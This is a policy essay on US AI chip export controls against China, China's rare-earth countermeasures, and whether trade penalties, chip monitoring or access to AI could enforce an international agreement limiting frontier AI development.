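Chinese companies go to great trouble to get American chips, which suggests that Chinese chips are not yet good enough. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand restricted AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle figure of 140,000. The range is wide because successful smuggling leaves few records. Huang told senators on December 3, 2026 that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China. Federal investigators are looking into rerouted chips, and the Commerce Department has restricted seven Asian companies, according to Nash (2026), in *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties*.

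Nvidia has responded by requiring foreign cloud companies that specialize in AI to install software that can help American auditors track its chips. Tracking should work better for whole data centers than for single servers, since a smuggler can disconnect a server or give false paperwork for it.

Renting was probably a more important source of computing power for leading Chinese developers, because it was often legal and gave them access to large, well-run clusters. Early market signs are consistent with the new rule hurting these developers. Data centers in Asia have begun looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, and the price of renting Nvidia's B300 chip fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in November, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This 7 percent fall is small, and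 other changes in supply or demand could explain it.

### The gap between Chinese and American models

The gap in computing power is far wider than the gap in the quality of the best models, which Asia Society put at two to three months. Chinese developers have used their chips efficiently and rented others abroad. They have also used distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. This lets them benefit from American computing power without having the chips.

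The gap may now be growing. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts it at up to nine months. The Business Times reports that Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing. Another Chinese company, Z.AI, missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, and the new rule could delay it until 2027.

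Both reports come from unnamed people familiar with the companies, and neither isolates the effect of chip controls. Z.AI was late partly because OpenAI and Anthropic had become better at blocking distillation. Moonshot's figure is a forecast that assumes a complete loss of access, which may not happen because data centers can apply for licenses or sell smaller amounts of computing power. Z.AI also found a partial workaround. In November it released GLM-5.4, based on a model with 750 billion parameters, and said a new design made it as good as models three or four times that size.

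If Moonshot is right, users will on average be three months further behind the frontier, even if each new model is as close to it as before on the day it appears. Moonshot's newest model is three months old on average with a release every six months, and six months old with a release every year.

That matters to countries that rely on Chinese open models as a substitute for American ones. In the earlier example, the threat of losing frontier AI deterred the open state if its substitute was six months behind, but not if it was only three months behind. American chip controls on China could therefore strengthen American leverage over other countries.

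### Did the controls create their own competitors?

The case that export controls delayed China rests on what Chinese companies say and do. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Chinese developers pay smugglers and rent servers in Malaysia, which they would not do if Huawei could sell them enough good chips. Four years after the first controls, Huawei's output is still a tiny fraction of Nvidia's, even with a large stock of foreign dies.

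Critics reply that the controls gave Chinese suppliers the customers they had lacked. Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95 percent to zero. Nvidia still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in its latest quarter, but it has stopped selling licensed H200s. Cambricon made a profit in the first half of 2025, and its revenue was more than 40 times that of a year earlier. Reuters reported in late 2025 that Beijing had told state-funded data centers to use only Chinese AI chips and was requiring chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new production lines from Chinese suppliers.

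To judge how much of China's push for chip self-sufficiency the export controls caused, we would need to know what China would have done without them. China was already trying to replace imports before the October 2022 controls. The government set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, worth about 139 billion yuan, and a year later set a goal of making 70 percent of the country's key components and materials at home by 2025. A second, larger fund followed in 2019. SMIC was shipping simple 7-nanometer chips by the summer of 2022.

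Earlier American measures also make it harder to isolate the effect of the October 2022 controls. The United States cut the telecoms company ZTE off from American parts in 2018, restricted Huawei from 2019, and stopped TSMC from making Huawei's chips in 2020. Comparing China before and after October 2022 will therefore attribute to the new controls a push for self-sufficiency that these measures started. The comparison has to be with a hypothetical China that had the same industrial policy and had experienced the same restrictions on ZTE and Huawei, but whose other companies could still buy the best foreign chips and tools.

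Without the controls, China would probably still have subsidized its chip industry heavily, but money alone had achieved little. The research firm IC Insights estimated that factories in China made only 16.7 percent of the chips the country used in 2021, and that Chinese-owned companies made less than half of those. Private companies preferred better foreign products, so Chinese suppliers had few demanding customers to learn from. The controls did far more to create a market for these suppliers than to create the political will for self-sufficiency.

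Loosening the controls does not necessarily end China's push for self-sufficiency. Some American officials argued for selling China enough chips to keep its developers dependent on American technology. But when the United States allowed H20 sales again in 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks and discouraged companies from buying the chips. By then, China's leaders had reason to think that the United States could cut off any supply again.

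Suppose China would match foreign AI chips in 2040 without export controls, but in 2034 with them. The controls would restrict China's access for 12 years but end foreign leverage six years earlier. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on which years matter most. Officials who expected AI to soon transform economic and military power had reason to accept it.

In *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, an essay in the newsletter Programmable Mutter, Henry Farrell describes this reasoning as a bet on AGI. If the United States built a self-improving system first, the leverage it had given up over China would hardly matter. Farrell doubted that AGI was near and thought the bet was going badly. AI has improved very quickly since then, which makes the bet look better, but the gap between American and Chinese models is small, so it is less clear that being first would bring a lasting advantage.

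The evidence so far suggests that export controls have slowed China more than they have helped it. But we should expect this early on even if critics are right that the controls speed self-sufficiency, because losing access hurts immediately, while new factories and suppliers take years to mature. If high-bandwidth memory becomes plentiful in China around 2030 and Chinese chipmaking tools follow, the balance could look quite different.

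### China's rare-earth threat

China has its own chokepoint, rare earths, and has used it to change American policy. In April 2025, two days after President Trump announced large tariffs, Beijing began requiring export licenses for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Carmakers ran short within weeks, and Ford closed a factory in Chicago for a week. The United States retaliated in May by stopping sales of chip design software to China, then lifted that ban in July after China agreed to speed up licenses. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that letting Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China again was part of the deal over magnets. Nvidia had lobbied hard for the same decision, so rare earths may not have been the only reason for it.

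Something similar happened that autumn. In September BIS extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it. In October China announced much broader rare-earth controls, which covered some foreign products containing tiny amounts of Chinese material. Trump and Xi Jinping met at the end of the month, and each side suspended its new rule for a year.

This coercion worked quickly. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that American industry had become deeply dependent on countries that could "hold it over our head," and Programmable Mutter notes that Washington scaled back its own threats to protect vital parts of its economy. The Korea Times reported that by November 2026 the administration had refused to add dozens of Chinese companies to its blacklist, and the same concern may help explain why. China's leverage has limits, though. Beijing denounced the chip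 bills in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*), but the United States still adopted the November rule.

China's use of this leverage also gave the United States a reason to reduce its dependence. In July 2025 the Defense Department agreed to invest $400 million in MP Materials, which runs the only large American rare-earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. Washington thus responded to a cut-off much as Beijing had, with public money and a protected market for domestic suppliers.

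### Is AI helping to replace foreign chip tools?

Chip designers already use AI. By early 2023, Synopsys' customers had used its AI software to help design more than 100 commercial chips. Google has used an AI system to arrange the components on several generations of its own AI chips, although outside researchers dispute that it does better than older methods. Another Google system, AlphaEvolve, simplified an arithmetic circuit that Google then included in a chip. In these examples, AI sped up parts of the work at companies that already had the best engineers and tools.

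Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences used AI to design a working processor in under five hours. It was roughly as capable as an Intel chip from about 1990, and a later version was comparable to a smartphone processor core of the 2010s. The automation is impressive, but it doesn't ease China's chip shortage, because China already has good chip designers and lacks chipmaking machines and memory.

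AI could help China soonest with software. Many developers stay with Nvidia because they wrote their programs for its CUDA software, and rewriting them for Huawei's chips takes skilled work. AI can do much of that rewriting and test the results immediately, without a factory. This would make Chinese chips more attractive to buyers but would not increase their supply.

There is no public evidence that AI has enabled a Chinese company to replace an advanced foreign chipmaking machine. The most important Chinese project described so far seems to have relied on human expertise. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine with the help of former ASML engineers and parts from older machines. The prototype could generate extreme-ultraviolet light but had not made working chips. The government's target for working chips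 was 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. Companies in a secret program have little reason to publicize any use of AI, so it may play a larger role than is publicly known.

Forecasts that AI will break this chokepoint depend on it taking over much of the engineering. If design and analysis took up four of the ten years needed to develop a machine, and AI made that part ten times faster, the project would still take 6.4 years. The other six years would go into polishing mirrors, building parts and testing them, which AI would shorten only if it also reduced the number of trials or ran the workshops. ASML can use AI too, so the machine China is trying to match will keep improving. Chip controls probably can't do much to prevent China from using AI this way, since designing a lithography machine would take only a small part of the computing power China already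 has.

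## Could economic penalties enforce an international agreement on AI?

The United States uses its chip controls to hold back a rival. Several writers propose using the same chokepoints in the chip supply chain to enforce an agreement among many countries, such as a ban on training the most dangerous AI models. Their proposals give some detail on how to catch a violator, but most offer little that would work if the violator were the United States or China.

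*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes the most complete system of trade penalties. An International AI Organization would audit how well each government regulates AI and certify those that meet its standards. A government might, for example, have to license any training run of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and any data center with more than 1,000 advanced chips. Certified states would ban imports of goods made using AI from uncertified states, and could also refuse to sell those states chips.

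Air travel already works much like this. A UN agency audits how countries oversee their airlines, and the United States can bar the airlines of a country that falls short. Trager and colleagues also draw on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. In 2000 it published a blacklist of 15 jurisdictions that included Russia. Russia passed a money-laundering law the next year and got off the list in 2002. So the fear of losing market access can influence even a large nuclear-armed state, although the demand in this case was modest and Russia badly needed foreign banks.

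Governments often leave the cost of punishing a violator to others. To prevent this, the organization could refuse to certify any state that didn't write the trade penalties into its own law. Governments would then have to act to avoid punishing a violator. But Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the departure of one key state could set off a cascade of others. Few governments would give up trade with China or the United States to keep their certification.

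A 2022 study found that treaties enforced through trade or finance were the most likely to achieve their aims. This may partly be a selection effect, since governments are probably most willing to accept such penalties in treaties they already intend to keep.

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a club led by the United States and its democratic allies, which together contribute more than 90 percent of the value of the chip supply chain. Staff of a central body would inspect members, members would review each other, and the most powerful members would also use their intelligence services. A violator would risk expulsion and the loss of frontier AI hardware and software. Losing the chips would make it harder for the violator to train forbidden models and would also hurt its economy, because ordinary businesses use the same chips.

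The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, wants to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents the institute's draft treaty. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 operations and monitors those above 10^22. The ban would prohibit even repeating the training of DeepSeek's R1 model, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations.

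Under the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. If each chip performed 400 trillion operations a second, 16 of them would reach the amount of computation that requires monitoring in 18 days and the banned amount in five years. A serious violator would therefore have to hide far more chips and the electricity they use. Scher and colleagues propose offering reluctant states security and access to AI infrastructure, and imposing economic sanctions if that is not enough. They accept that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

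*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes using chip tracking and export controls mainly against terrorists and small pariah states. The superpowers would restrain each other by threatening sabotage, from cyberattacks that quietly spoil a training run to strikes on data centers. Sabotage doesn't depend on trade, so self-sufficiency would not protect a country from it. But Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over seemingly harmless research. They think either country might risk war if the rival's AI were clearly improving itself very fast.

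### Who could penalize the leaders?

In Miller's account of nuclear sanctions, a threat deters only a target that believes it and depends on the country making it. A small state that trained a forbidden model on imported chips would fit this description well, but the United States and China would not, because each controls important chokepoints and has a huge home market. By the earlier formula, a country that buys a tenth of its goods abroad and could replace them fairly easily would lose only 2.1 percent of its income if all trade stopped. That loss would hardly deter a government that expected superintelligence to make it dominant. The loss would be larger if the imports were hard to replace, as rare-earth magnets are.

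The threat of penalties would also be hard to believe. Trager and colleagues point out that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council share an interest in keeping other states from getting nuclear weapons, but their interests in AI diverge. Any of them could veto UN sanctions. An agreement that limited the leading AI powers would also resemble nuclear disarmament more than nonproliferation, and sanctions have never made any of the five disarm.

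*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2025) finds no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. When the United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, it still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons and then secretly expanded its program.

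Penalties matter less if the leading countries have little wish to break the rules. Rendall and colleagues see no obvious public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, though they worry that American talk of a race could provoke it to try. If both governments feared losing control of AI, each might accept limits for as long as the other did. The main penalty for cheating would then be that the other side resumed development too. The 1972 American-Soviet treaty on missile defenses worked this way, with no sanctions but a right for either side to leave on six months' notice. Resuming development would be a poor remedy if the cheater had already gained a lead the other side couldn't close.

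### The timing problem

Unlike a nuclear weapon, advanced AI might help a country make medicine or machine tools. A state that broke an AI agreement could use the forbidden AI to replace its imports, and a trade penalty could lose much of its force before it took effect.

In this invented example, a state values breaking the agreement at 15 percent of one year's income. At first, a complete trade cutoff would cost it 10 percent of its income a year. Other states are certain to impose the cutoff and keep it for five years. The table shows the total cost of the cutoff as a percentage of one year's income.

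| Cutoff begins | AI replaces no imports | AI halves the annual loss each year | AI halves it each year until the cutoff, then progress stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 50 | 19.4 | 50 |
| After one year | 50 | 9.7 | 25 |
| After two years | 50 | 4.8 | 12.5 |

If AI replaces no imports, the threat of a cutoff deters the state even when the cutoff comes two years late. If AI keeps halving the loss, only an immediate cutoff deters it. A cutoff that also stopped the state's progress, perhaps by depriving it of chips and spare parts, would still deter it if it came one year late, but not two.

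Halving the loss every year is an extreme assumption. Germany and South Africa took years to replace single products, and even with a better AI model, someone or something still has to build the refinery. With a two-year delay and uninterrupted progress by the state, the threat fails in this example only if the loss halves in less than about 2.1 years.

But governments may take longer than two years to act. Iranian exiles revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002, but the Security Council did not impose sanctions until December 2006. A violator might also frighten other governments out of responding. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe an AI-enabled cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure. A state with such a weapon would be hard to punish even if it still imported most of its food.

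### Could monitors catch a violator early?

Supporters of an agreement want to stop a violator before its AI can do any of this. Scher and colleagues consider that practical because frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips from a concentrated supply chain. Monitors could track new chips as factories make them and look for existing ones through company reports, electricity use and whistleblowers. Features built into the chips might also help. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of such features, notes researcher Haydn Belfield's proposal for a "Secure Chips Agreement" modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. O'Keefe cautions that nobody knows how well the chip features would withstand a determined government.

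Acting early is also difficult, because governments would have to penalize a state for gathering chips before it had built anything dangerous. Some alarms would be false, and a state with a good excuse could delay a response for months.

A violator cut off from new chips would also keep the ones it already had. That matters most for the United States, whose companies own a large share of the world's AI chips. China makes few advanced chips of its own, and a cutoff would affect it sooner.

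Limits on computing also become less effective as algorithms improve. Suppose the computing needed for a given level of ability fell by two-thirds each year. In a little over four years, developers could match a model that takes 10^26 operations today using only 10^24. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict some research as well, but that would be harder to verify than limits on chips, which inspectors can count.

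### What each power could withhold from the other

The United States and China both still need foreign inputs for their AI industries. But Taiwan and South Korea, which supply the United States with chips and memory, rely on American protection, so they are unlikely to cut off those supplies to enforce an AI treaty. China is the supplier most likely to do so, and its rare-earth controls won concessions from Washington in 2025.

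The two countries might therefore enforce an agreement against each other, one by restricting chips and the other by restricting rare earths. Their trade truce in the autumn of 2025 suggests that they can bargain this way. But a secret training run would be much harder to detect than a breach of that truce, which either country could easily see.

This mutual dependence may not last, since both governments are paying to end their own dependence. Scher and colleagues warn that the longer governments wait for an agreement, the more likely supply bottlenecks are to ease. O'Keefe thinks Chips for Peace would be "seriously weakened" if China built an independent chip industry and did not join.

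### Access to AI as a reward

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offers its members peaceful nuclear technology, and an AI agreement could similarly offer its members AI. O'Keefe suggests subsidized use of frontier models, help in adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity, or cash. But a state could take the benefits and then leave. A provider can end access to a model on its own servers but can't take back model weights that a member has copied. Members may want the weights because they can't be taken back, especially since the United States quickly withdrew two models in June 2026.

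The United States has already used access to chips to favor friendly countries. The AI Diffusion Rule would have sorted countries into three groups, with almost no restrictions on a few close allies (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). In January 2026, Israel and Qatar joined the same American-led framework within 48 hours of each other, which the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026) treats as a diplomatic achievement for AI. Their joining is weak evidence that access to AI can persuade countries to accept restraint, because both already had close security ties with the United States, and joining a partnership is much easier than letting inspectors into data centers.

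Such rewards suit countries that are behind in AI. The United States already has frontier AI, so access to it would not be a reward. China would like to buy better chips, but they would also make it easier for China to leave the agreement later. Each of the two countries most needs proof that the other is keeping to the limits, and shared access to AI can't provide that.

### Where diplomacy stands

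The first calls to slow AI down in 2026 came from inside the industry. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government, in an open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*, to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They did not ask for penalties on countries that refused to slow down.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk responded favorably, according to Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). Karpf questions whether the industry should police itself and points out that Amodei's company is winning the race.

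*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed in November with principles for legislation. Developers would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their companies, and the government could block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but would have developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. These rules would bind companies, and none would penalize a foreign state that let its developers go faster. The proposed wait is about as long as the smallest estimates of the American lead over China, so American developers would probably resist waiting repeatedly unless Chinese developers waited too.

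Britain has the most prominent plan for an agreement between governments. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported in September that the prime minister was presenting Britain as an honest broker. On November 30 Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails":

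- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and bad actors can't get hold of it.

Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, is to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports the institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. A government would struggle to justify penalizing another for failing a safety test that is not trusted.

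Burnham's announcement included no trade measures or other penalties for countries that break the rules. The G20 could not impose any, since it works by consensus and its declarations are not legally binding. Individual members could use the standards in their own import laws, as Trager and colleagues suggest, but Britain is unlikely to do so first. It wants an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

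Voluntary standards can acquire penalties later. The Financial Action Task Force issued its first recommendations in 1990 and its first blacklist in 2000. For AI, winning the support of the two leading powers is the harder part. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China. Rendall and colleagues count the Trump administration among the critics who oppose AI regulation for fear of losing ground to competitors.
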